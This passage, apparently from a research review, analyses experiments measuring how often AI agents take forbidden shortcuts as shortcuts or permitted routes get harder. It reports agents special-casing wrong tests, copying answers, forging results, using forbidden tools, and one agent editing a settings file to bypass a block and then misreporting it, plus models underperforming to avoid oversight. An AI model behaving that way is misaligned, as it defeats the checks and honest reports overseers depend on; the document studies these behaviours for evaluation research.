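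Parameters can have this kind of effect too. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models pairs of email tools that differed in the name of one parameter. The models picked a tool 1 to 10% of the time when its "to" parameter was renamed "recipient_id" and 35 to 51% of the time when it was renamed "receiver". A plausible reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an internal number instead of an email address, so the tool looks wrong for the job. A cybersecurity tool with no parameters may also look wrong for the job, because the agent cannot specify which machine or setting to change.

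*BiasBusters* (2025), by contrast, compared 50 ordinary tools, grouped by the job they did, and found that the number of parameters had little consistent influence on which tool a model picked. How well a tool's description matched the request mattered more. But this is a correlation across tools that also differed in other ways, and removing every parameter from one tool is a bigger change than having three instead of four.

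Parameters might also serve as a sign of permission. The cybersecurity task is the only one whose tool list describes the risky tool as applied under an authorised change request. If one of the required values referred to that request, filling it in would have made the call look like an approved procedure, and a version without it would look more like acting alone. The agent would then use the tool less because it was more reluctant, even though the call took less work.

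Changing a tool's parameters can affect how often a model succeeds with it, as well as how often the model chooses it. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers rewrote the same tools in up to 32 equivalent ways, such as by merging two tools or splitting one action over several calls. Success rates for the 11 models ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the version. So an experimenter can't assume that a version with fewer fields is easier for a given model.

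A cleaner design would leave the parameters alone, so that the tool looks the same at both levels, and change only how the agent gets the values. The prompt would list them at the easy level, and the agent would have to look them up at the harder level.

### Easy and hard problems with one wrong test

Sometimes the barrier is part of the task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) took 80 easy and 80 hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and had Claude Sonnet 4 make the first test of each problem subtly wrong. The agent gets three attempts, and after a failed attempt it sees the expected and actual output of each test. It can also end the session without submitting a program. The researchers count a run as gaming if the program passes every test, including the wrong one.

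This is the same basic design as ImpossibleBench, but comparing easy and hard problems adds a barrier. To pass every test, the agent has to write a special case for the wrong test and still get all the others right. Getting the others right takes much more skill on a hard problem. An agent that can see every expected answer could in principle copy them all into its program, but the prompt cuts long tests short, so copying won't always work.

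Of the eight settings in the study, the easy problems were among the three with the highest average gaming rates and the hard problems were not, though the order differed between models. Incapacity could explain this without any change in willingness. Suppose an agent can solve the rest of the problem 90% of the time when it is easy and 40% of the time when it is hard, and adds the special case in half of the runs where it has a working program. It would game 45% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones.

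Some of the fall may also come from agents not realizing that the test is wrong. An agent with a correct program can tell this on an easy problem, but on a hard one it may assume that its own program is at fault and use up its three attempts looking for a bug that isn't there.

The published gaming rate can't separate these causes, but the experiment recorded other data that could help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had a language model check the final programs for special cases. This comes closer to measuring attempts, because it can catch an agent that writes a special case but fails another test. An agent that ends the session must also say whether it couldn't solve the problem, spotted a mistake in it, or stopped for another reason. If the hard problems mainly lead more agents to say they couldn't solve them, the agents are running out of ability. Reporting the mistake on an easy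 problem, where the agent could have written the special case, is much better evidence of restraint.

### Giving the agent more room to reason

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also kept the tasks the same and varied how much the agent could reason. The Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low budget of 2,480 tokens and a high budget of 16,000, while the OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro used their built-in low and high settings. Averaged over the eight tasks, all six models gamed more at the high setting. The increase was clearest for the OpenAI models, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six models.

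Like the effort settings discussed earlier, a larger reasoning budget can affect the agent's ability, how much effort a task takes and what the agent notices. It can also give the agent time to decide against an exploit. With a larger budget, every model gamed at least one task less. In one task, the agent is a sales representative who can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. With more reasoning, the Claude models did this less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it more often.

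The two Claude models also ran without reasoning, and their gaming rates were then the highest, or tied for the highest, of any setting. Saving effort could explain this if the exploits were the quickest way to finish. But an agent that answers immediately also has no chance to reconsider, so the result may have nothing to do with effort. Changing the reasoning budget affects too many things in the agent to substitute for changing the barrier.

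Training can lower a barrier in a similar way. In four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32 to 170% more often than the version without it. The increase averaged 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the increase is due to ability, since the versions without that training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. The training may also have made the models more willing to cheat, particularly if it rewarded similar exploits in code.

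### The missing levels

An experiment with only two barrier levels can't show how the exploit rate changes between them. Suppose a developer wants to know the rate for a barrier half as high as Thaman's four defences. If the log-odds fall evenly, it would be about 2.3%. If agents keep exploiting until the barrier exceeds their ability, it could still be 6.5%. If the smallest obstacle is enough to cause the full drop, as it was for the two models in Roth and colleagues' word game that stopped reading the answer file at the first step, the rate would already be 0.8%. All three curves fit the two measured rates, but only the second has a threshold that a somewhat more capable agent might cross.

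Two points also don't give the rate at zero difficulty unless one of them is measured at zero difficulty. Even in Thaman's unhardened environment, an agent has to find an exploit and carry it out. If the typical exploit takes two steps more than a trivial one and each step lowers the log-odds by 1, the rate for a trivial exploit would be about 34%. If the extra steps don't affect the log-odds, the rate would stay at 6.5%. The risky tool without parameters is much closer to zero difficulty, since the agent only has to call it, but that experiment lacks the harder levels.

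Thaman reports six of the 16 possible combinations of the four defences. Testing the others would add data points but wouldn't place them on a scale of difficulty, because the defences block different exploits and an environment with two defences isn't necessarily twice as hard as an environment with one. The difficulty of using the risky tool would be easier to vary in steps. Sehwag and colleagues already make the agent call other tools to find the safe tool's parameters, and a program checks in advance that the agent can find them all. An experimenter could do the same for the risky tool, keeping its parameters fixed and requiring zero, one, two, four or eight lookups to fill them in.

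## Experiments that make the permitted route harder instead

An agent may leave an easy shortcut unused because the permitted route is easy too, as with a bug that takes one line to fix. The agent's choice depends on how hard the shortcut is relative to the permitted route. An experimenter can test this by leaving the shortcut unchanged and making the permitted route harder. The test file then looks equally private and is equally easy to reach at every level of difficulty, which was not true of most experiments that made the shortcut harder.

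In the uptake formula, the difficulty of the permitted route is part of the gain, g. Let h be the number of steps the permitted route takes and V the value the agent puts on finishing the task. Let s_x be the chance of finishing with the extreme option and s_p the chance of finishing by the permitted route. Then

g = V · (s_x − s_p) + k·h

The gain from taking the shortcut grows when the permitted route is less likely to succeed, and also when it takes longer, if the agent minds extra steps. Suppose an agent has a reluctance of 4, places a value of 6 on finishing and does not mind extra steps, and the shortcut always works. The agent takes the shortcut in 2% of runs if the permitted route also always works, 27% if it works half the time, and 88% if it never works. The agent's reluctance is the same in all three cases, so a rate of 2% on easy tasks is a poor predictor of its behavior on hard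 ones.

### Standard and hard variants

Every task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes in a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, more irrelevant files, awkward inputs, stricter formats and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available exploits are the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones.

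All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard variants, and the table shows eight of them. Its last column gives the rate expected if a model were equally likely to use an exploit at every tool call, so that only the length of the run mattered. For example, o3 avoided exploits in 88.2% of standard runs, so over 23 calls instead of 12 it would avoid them in 0.882^(23/12) = 78.6% of runs.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard, if only length mattered |
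|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the models with the highest rates, longer runs could account for most or all of the rise. An agent that makes more calls has more chances to come across the grader's files, even if it is no more willing to use them. The rates of the models that started low rose by more than the estimate, which is better evidence that harder work made the exploits more attractive. Their counts are small, though, and Thaman notes that the rise from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't statistically significant on its own. It is more convincing that the rate rose for all 13 models, which would happen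 only about once in 8,000 times if each were equally likely to rise or fall.

Thaman concludes that developers' training suppresses exploits only below a threshold of complexity, where honest solutions remain manageable. But the experiment compared only two levels, so a gradual rise in exploits would fit the figures just as well. The tighter limits also complicate the interpretation, because having too little time may make the permitted route impossible rather than just more work. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero forged the results of a model it was supposed to train, its reasoning mentioned "time constraints".

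### Chains of tasks

Thaman also lengthened the honest work by chaining up to seven tasks together, with each task depending on the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. They rose most steeply for the models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

Thaman attributes the jump to whether the agent can check its own work. In the first four steps of every task family it can, for example by counting rows or comparing formats. The fifth step is the first where the grader uses a hidden check. In one family, the grader tests the agent's model on unseen data, and in another it runs the agent's repair script on unseen requests. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass may find a forged result more appealing. In the formula, the agent's estimate of s_p drops.

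Some evidence goes against this account. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as counting the functions in a program, showed the same general trend, though their mean exploit rate at length five was 2.3%, compared with 8.1% for the main tasks. The simple tasks have no hidden test that begins at the fifth step, so length probably matters as well. The jump is also based on only about five chains, which is 8.1% of the 65 five-task chains run across all models (five per model). Moving the hidden check to the third step would directly test Thaman's explanation, since the jump should move with it if the explanation is correct.

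### Harder games

Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of honest play over five levels in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The answer file and a bug in the game's code were available at every level.

| Level | Wordle: guesses allowed | Tower of Hanoi: disks (fewest legal moves) | 15-Puzzle: random moves used to shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
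| 1 | 6 | 3 (7) | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (15) | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 (31) | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 (63) | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 (127) | 50 |

The researchers tested the same five models as in the experiment on hidden answer files, with ten games per model at each level, or 750 games in all. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate is based on ten games, so a single game changes it by ten percentage points. The overall direction is therefore more reliable than the shape of any one curve.

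Honest play gets harder in the Tower of Hanoi because the agent has to make more moves. In Wordle the agent has no extra work, but with two guesses it can win honestly only by luck. Fewer guesses also make the game shorter, so longer runs can't explain a rise in cheating in Wordle, though they might in Thaman's experiment. File commands don't count as turns, so exploring the file system becomes more attractive when guesses are few. In one game with two guesses, the model began by reading the source code. It called the bug with short words a "cheat mechanism", decided to exploit it, then looked for more hints and found the file with the answer.

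Of the two shortcuts in the Tower of Hanoi, the answer file saves planning and the bug saves moves. The file lists the best sequence of moves, but an agent with seven disks still has to make all 127 of them. The bug allows a larger disk to go on a smaller one, which cuts the number of moves to 13. With three disks, the bug only cuts it from seven to five. If agents mainly want to avoid extra moves, use of the bug should rise with the number of disks more than use of the file. Roth and colleagues count both as hacks in this experiment, so the combined rate can't show whether agents were saving moves or planning.

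### Blocking the permitted route

The permitted route is hardest when it doesn't work at all. In May 2026, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published an experiment in which ten models did seven workplace tasks at a command line. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbid. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down the team's services, request an extension and record a decision, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use a higher-priority account that isn't its own.

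The researchers wrote eight versions of each task. Most differ from a baseline in one respect, such as whether anyone is monitoring the agent, how much is at stake or whether the official procedure works. Each of the ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

In the baseline, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%). When the official tools were present but couldn't complete the task, they took it in 37 of 210 (17.6%). This rise of 15.7 percentage points was the largest effect in the study. The rise may be slightly overstated, because a later review of the logs found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to tamper with anything in two of the 37 runs. The scoring program seems to have counted commands that read a file as attempts to write one.

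The baseline rate is weak evidence about restraint, because agents had hardly any need for the shortcut. When the official procedure worked, they completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by following it. In 74 of the 83 shortcut cases that the review confirmed across all versions, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In 69 of the 83, the agent had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits, so ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation.

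Some agents removed the block. In a task about saving a training run before a cost control shuts it down, Kimi K2.6 edited a settings file so that the official route no longer counted as blocked, then reported that it had not changed the cost controls. Another model may lack the skill to do this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their blocked version tests both the ability and the willingness to get around the block.

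### Temporary and permanent failure

Qi and colleagues compared temporary and permanent failure, using the normal and risky tools from their experiment on parameters. The normal tool either made the agent wait and then worked on the next valid try, or never worked at all. Permanent failure raised use of the risky tool in 18 of 21 combinations of model and field of work and lowered it in none. About half of the confidence intervals excluded zero. In cybersecurity, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when the failure was temporary, but used it in 42 of 102 runs when the failure was permanent, each time after the normal tool had failed.

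Three of the 18 rises are harder to attribute to the failure. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and MiMo often used the risky cybersecurity tool without first trying the normal one, so in those runs they couldn't have known the normal one was broken. When Qi and colleagues counted only the risky calls that followed a reported failure, use of the risky tool rose in 14 pairings and fell in these three.

The agents also had more chances to use the risky tool when the failure was permanent. After a temporary failure, the run can end as soon as the normal tool works. After a permanent one, the agent can't finish the task by the permitted route, and if it replies without calling a tool, it is asked to continue. The run continues until the agent uses the risky tool or reaches a limit on turns or calls. The rise in risky tool use may come partly from longer runs and from repeated requests that look like encouragement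 to find another way. Letting the agent end the run by reporting the failure would remove both problems.

### Higher stakes

Raising the stakes had much less effect than blocking the permitted route. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues described success as critical, the rate of shortcuts stayed the same, and adding an existential threat lowered it by 0.5 percentage points. In their three games, Roth and colleagues used prompts that ranged from a request to win to a warning that another model would replace the agent if it lost. The effect was also marginal overall, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under the stronger threats.

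The formula suggests that agents could care about the stakes and still not use the shortcut more when the stakes rise. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only in versions where the official procedure worked. When both routes lead to success, making success more valuable makes both more attractive, so the agent has almost no added reason to choose the shortcut. For the agent with a reluctance of 4 and a permitted route that works 99% of the time, doubling the value of finishing from 3 to 6 leaves its use of the shortcut at about 2%. If the permitted route never works, the same change raises it from 27% to 88%. A more informative test would therefore raise the stakes while the permitted route is blocked.

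A test of this kind by Qi and colleagues doesn't support the prediction. With the normal tool permanently broken, they compared low and high levels of eight kinds of pressure, including financial results, loss of time and loyalty to a team. Use of the risky tool rose with higher pressure in 28 of 168 comparisons, fell in 43 and stayed the same in 97. However, each side of a comparison had at most six runs, and the pressure was a passage added to the instructions, which may not change how much an agent values finishing.

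### Missing rules

During long tasks, an agent can also lose access to the rules. When the record of its work becomes too long, the software around the agent may replace it with a summary. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens when the summary keeps the goal but leaves out the restrictions. Their benchmark, FORGE-BENCH, published in September 2026, simulates workplace tasks such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. They varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see the rules, and whether a forbidden tool became available. Five models did six tasks under every combination, for 1,200 runs.

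| Rules in view | Forbidden tool available | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

The two zeros are automatic, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have. Urgency mattered less than the other factors, raising the overall rate by 3.2 percentage points. In runs with a forbidden tool and no rules, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the rate for MiniMax M2.7 fell slightly.

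Ying and colleagues say that a safe path is always open, but an agent that stays on it may not reach the goal. In one task, the agent prepares to undo a faulty software release, and the trial run fails. It is then supposed to report the problem and wait for the person in charge, so it can follow the rules but can't get the service working again by itself.

Agents broke rules they could still see in only one of the six tasks, which can be worked out from the published totals. In that task, the agent has to recover a missing software file using only the project's own resources, and report the task as blocked if that fails. The task produced 78 violations. Only 50 of its runs combined missing rules with an available forbidden tool, so at least 28 of the violations must have happened while the rules were visible, and there were only 28 such violations across all six tasks. The researchers label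 only this task "path exhaustion", which suggests that the permitted ways of reaching the goal run out.

The same arithmetic gives the results by model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 used outside resources in all ten of their runs when the rule was in view and the forbidden tool was available. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in eight of ten, and hy4-preview and GLM-5.3 Flash never did. Once the summary left out the rule, all five models used outside resources in every run.

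In ten further tasks, all urgent and with a forbidden tool available, agents took unauthorised actions in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 with them. In the examples Ying and colleagues give, the agent's instructions are only to provide a plan or a recommendation and then hand over, so an agent that stops has done its job even if the underlying problem remains. That may be why agents always followed a visible rule in these tasks but often broke one when they had to recover the file themselves.

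### A price or implied permission

Agents may take more shortcuts when the permitted route fails because they can no longer finish the task honestly, and they want to finish it more than they want to avoid the shortcut. But an agent might also treat the failure as implied permission. People who set a task usually want it done, and an employee who can't use the normal procedure during an emergency may reasonably assume that an exception is acceptable.

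GLM-5.1 seems to have reasoned this way in the task about cloud credits. It scaled down the services, was still 500 credits short and took the missing credits from another team. It reported the transfer openly and said the finance department would reconcile it later. Qi and colleagues' agents could reach such an interpretation even more easily, since their prompt warned about the risky tool without explicitly prohibiting it.

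In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked versions of three tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then tried three changes separately: adding a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, stating the specific limit in the prompt, and giving the agent a tool for reporting that it was blocked, which counted as completing the task. Each change reduced shortcuts to 4 of 18 runs.

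The reminder and the stated limit don't make the shortcut any less useful, so the fall in its use suggests that the agents had misread the rule or given it too little attention. The reporting tool does reduce the gain from the shortcut, because it gives the agent a permitted way to finish. If agents' restraint depends on what they give up, the tool should make them use the shortcut less. But agents can infer from the tool that the people in charge would accept a report, so it may also change what they think is permitted.

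Gemini 3.1 Pro originally took the shortcut in 7 of 9 runs. It took it in none with the reminder and in one with each of the other two changes. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 of 9 runs to four with the reminder and three with each of the other changes. Implied permission could therefore explain most of Pro's shortcuts but only about half of Flash's. In one run where Flash still took the shortcut, it acknowledged that transferring credits was outside the standard procedure and then did it anyway. In another run, Pro reversed a transfer to respect the ban, but later decided that the other team's credits were an internal resource and took them again. An agent that changes its reading of a rule when the rule gets in the way may be responding to the gain, even if the reasons it gives are about permission.

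The same kind of reinterpretation may explain why results differ between two coding benchmarks whose tests a model can't pass honestly. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the expected answer is wrong. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes problems with several correct answers where the test accepts only one. For example, one problem asks for a pair of numbers, the first of which can be any positive whole number, but the test requires 20250126. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its program on 4 of 9 such problems. They compare this with about 0% in a similar setting with wrong answers, and suggest that models are more willing to copy an answer that is at least correct. However, the prompts also differed, and nine problems is a very small sample.

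A graded version of the blocked-route experiment could help separate the two explanations. The experimenter would tell the agent how often the permitted route works, let it try only one route, and state at every success rate that the rule applies even if the permitted route fails. At success rates of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0%, the agent that has a reluctance of 4 and places a value of 6 on finishing would take the shortcut in 2, 8, 27, 62 and 88% of runs. An agent that had relied on implied permission should stay near zero at every rate, because the statement rules that permission out. Repeating the experiment without the statement would show whether the agent had relied on implied permission.

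### A model that stays at zero

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any version of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, even when the permitted route was blocked. This is stronger evidence of restraint than taking no shortcuts when the permitted route works, because here the shortcut was useful. It also counts against the idea that the models are merely satisficers, since a satisficer with no scruples would have taken the shortcut once it had no permitted way to finish.

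However, even when the permitted route is blocked, an agent may leave the extreme option unused because it is unable to use it. The normal tool was also permanently broken in Qi and colleagues' chemistry task, yet at least one model didn't use the risky tool until that tool required no parameters.

The results for hy4-preview and GLM-5.3 Flash on the missing software file are more complete. Both models used outside resources in all ten runs without the rule and in none of ten with it. So they knew about the resources, could use them and had a reason to, and only the rule stopped them. But they held back because they were following an instruction they could see, which would not protect anyone if the instruction were left out of a summary.

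Like any flat curve, a zero here can't show that the models would follow the rule whatever the gain, only that finishing this particular task wasn't worth breaking it. The models may also be following a learned habit of reporting obstacles, which would produce the same zero even if they never weighed the rule against the gain. The two models that stayed at zero in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study had only 21 runs each with the official procedure blocked.

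### Falling rates on fixed benchmarks

Relative difficulty also complicates comparisons between older and newer models. On a fixed set of tasks, the honest work is easier for a more capable model, so that model has less reason to cheat. Its exploit rate can be lower than an older model's even if it is no more restrained.

Gabor and colleagues raise this worry about their own results. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems along with access to the tests, so an agent could copy the expected answers or edit the test files. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer and more capable ones cheated less. But because the problems stayed the same, the researchers can't rule out that the newer models still cheat on harder tasks. Results from Thaman's benchmark give some support to this possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved most of the standard variants honestly and used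 no exploits on them, but both used a few on the hard variants.

The problems with an arbitrary expected answer provide a partial check. A better programmer is hardly more likely to guess that a test's expected answer is 20250126, so capability does much less to make the honest route easier on these problems. Cheating by Anthropic's reasoning models fell here too, which is weak evidence of a real change in propensity, since there are only nine such problems. GPT-5 and o4-mini had higher cheating rates on them than the other models.

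A fairer comparison would match the difficulty of honest work to each model. The experimenter would first remove the shortcut and find tasks that each model solves about half the time, then put the shortcut back and compare how often the models take it. Stronger models would get harder problems, but all the models would have about the same chance of succeeding without cheating.

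## Measuring what the agent can do at each difficulty level

Matching the honest work to each model's ability doesn't show how well each model could carry out the extreme option. A capability curve plots an agent's chance of success at each difficulty level when it tries that option. Comparing this curve with the uptake curve shows at which levels inability could explain low uptake and at which it can't.

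To measure how well the agent can edit the test file, an experimenter can rerun the task and tell the agent to edit the tests, for instance because the expected answer is out of date. Only permitting the edit isn't enough, because the agent may still prefer to repair the program. Runs in which the agent tried to edit the tests despite being forbidden aren't a good substitute either, since it may try only when it expects to succeed.

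Suppose the agent gets 100 runs per level with the instruction to edit and 100 with the edit forbidden. The numbers are invented.

| Files to change | Completed when told to edit | Completed when forbidden | Implied attempt rate when forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 24% | 25% |
| 16 | 90% | 6% | 7% |
| 64 | 20% | 1% | 5% |

The completion rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of success, so dividing the third column by the second gives the fourth. At sixteen files, the agent finished the edit in only 6 runs. If it had tried every time, it would have finished in about 90 and failed in about 10, so inability can't be the main reason for the low uptake.

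From one file to sixteen, uptake falls from 40% to 6% while ability hardly changes, so nearly all of that fall comes from the agent trying less often. From sixteen files to sixty-four, the implied attempt rate hardly changes, and most of the further fall in uptake comes from failed attempts.

The agent's logs provide a check. If they show that the agent started the edit in 30 rather than 7 of the forbidden runs at sixteen files, it finished only a fifth of its attempts, compared with 90% when told to edit. In that case, it probably had second thoughts or gave up early. The comparison is fair only if the instruction to edit doesn't also reveal where the files are, because that would give the agent help it lacks in the forbidden runs.

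### Capability curves from rated demands

An experimenter can't always measure success directly, because the agent may refuse the instruction or the option may be too dangerous to carry out even in a test. The experimenter can instead rate what the option demands and predict the agent's success from its record on other tasks with similar demands.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for text questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5 and above. Most cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, or areas of knowledge. One covers volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people agreed on levels for a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's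 ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

Zhou and colleagues draw a model's curve for one demand using only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. Otherwise a model might fail an easy reasoning question because it lacked some obscure fact. They fit a logistic curve to the share of right answers at each level and define the model's ability as the level where it succeeds half the time.

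For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the level 5 questions were repeated 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

An experimenter could rate each level of an extreme option in the same way and use the agent's curves to estimate its chance of success. The volume scale would be particularly useful for checking that the levels differ only in effort. Ten simple additions marked as one question are harder than a single addition because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, but they take no more mathematical skill. Spreading an answer over more files should likewise raise the volume rating and leave the others almost unchanged. If the other ratings also rise, the harder levels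 require more skill as well as more effort.

The predictions are good, but not enough to replace a direct test. A predictor based on the ratings scored 0.84 on questions like those it was trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A forbidden shortcut in a working environment is probably less like the training questions than another text benchmark is.

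The curves are also least certain for the strongest models. The best of the 15 models, such as OpenAI's o1, still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so the questions were not hard enough to show where these models fail. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to every curve, with zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight, so any ability estimate above 5 depends partly on that choice. This matters less at the easy end, where restraint is easiest to detect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues later adapted the rating method to propensities, with GPT-4.1 as the rater.

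### Abilities that agents leave unused

Predicting success from ability assumes that the agent does its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this on tasks where nothing was forbidden. They call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities to reach the goal it has been given, and they score it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-effort result − random result)

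A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model measures several times and averages the results. In another, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task adds building, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one the model chose and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt. The last task combines measuring, dividing and building.

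To estimate the full-effort result, Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability separately. For the tall tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose the simulated towers average 17 centimetres, towers of two random blocks average 15, and the model's own towers average 16.2. Its score is then 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. (The heights are invented.)

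The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and ability test 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when it only had to report the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than other models when they also had to plan them.

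Neither the length of the conversation nor a lack of encouragement seems to account for the shortfall. Long conversations can make models less accurate, but the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still shorter than its abilities predicted. Everitt and colleagues also read the logs and found little sign that the models lacked the planning ability to see how the parts of a task fit together. The models nearly always had the right approach, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best.

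These models are old, and the more recent agents described earlier tended to make too many tool calls. But the experiment shows that a model can leave an ability unused even when no rule discourages it. If an agent could edit sixteen test files in 90% of runs but does so in only 6%, part of the gap may be slackness. The experimenter could check by giving the agent a larger task that includes a permitted chore of the same length, such as renaming a setting in sixteen files. If the agent finishes the chore in 85% of runs, slackness explains little of why it rarely edits the test files.

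The goal-directedness (GD) score alone can't distinguish a lazy agent from a scrupulous one. In a task with a forbidden shortcut, either agent gets a lower score for leaving the shortcut unused. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require this kind of partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

Simulation is useful for extreme options that nobody should carry out, because the experimenter can test each part separately in a harmless setting. If an agent finds a hidden file in 95% of runs, decrypts a file in 98% and copies an answer correctly in 99%, it should complete all three steps in about 92% of runs, as long as the failures are independent.

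### Showing that the agent could do the forbidden thing

Qi and colleagues checked what their models could do by counting the runs in which an agent called the normal tool at least once when that tool was permanently broken. The share was above 86% in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and field of work. In the other three, all in cybersecurity, models often went straight to the risky tool. Qi and colleagues conclude that the models' use of the risky tool was not due to an inability to act as authorised.

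That conclusion is sound for the models that used the risky tool, but it doesn't help with those that left it alone. Calling the normal tool shows that a model can make a tool call, not that it can supply the values the risky tool requires. Having to supply those values seems to have kept at least one model from using the risky chemistry tool. Runs in which the prompt tells the agent to use the risky tool would be a better reference.

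The reference works better for the two other kinds of forbidden behaviour in the same study, because ability at the permitted action is good evidence of ability at the forbidden one when the forbidden action takes no extra skill. In one test, models filled in a record from given facts, and in the reference runs they did so faithfully 397 times out of 420. A model that can enter the true figure can also enter a false one. In the other test, models correctly answered between 79.1% and 89.1% of questions on hazardous subjects, and a model that knows the right answer can choose a wrong one.

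The hazardous questions also show how far a test can understate ability. When the models were told to answer incorrectly if a right answer could help someone do harm, their accuracy fell by 19.6 to 39.3 percentage points on these questions and by at most 3.8 on harmless ones. Models may also underperform without being told to. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work in which models did so during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

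A low capability curve is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent can do than a high one. If an agent succeeds in 90% of the runs where it is told to edit the tests, it can edit them, whatever its motives. If it succeeds in 20%, it may be unable to do better or may be holding back.

### Permitted shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed two workplace conditions in which the shortcut was permitted. It would help with the task in one but not in the other. The table lists them with the two conditions in which the shortcut was forbidden, and includes a combination that the researchers didn't run.

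| Shortcut | Useful for the task? | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | Works | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
| Permitted | Yes | Works | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| Permitted | No | Works | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden | Yes | Blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |
| Permitted | Yes | Blocked | Not tested |

Agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that had no use, so curiosity and carelessness explain few of the cases in which agents took a shortcut. Removing the prohibition on a useful shortcut raised the rate at which agents took it from 1.9% to 8.1%, which suggests that the rule was stopping some of them.

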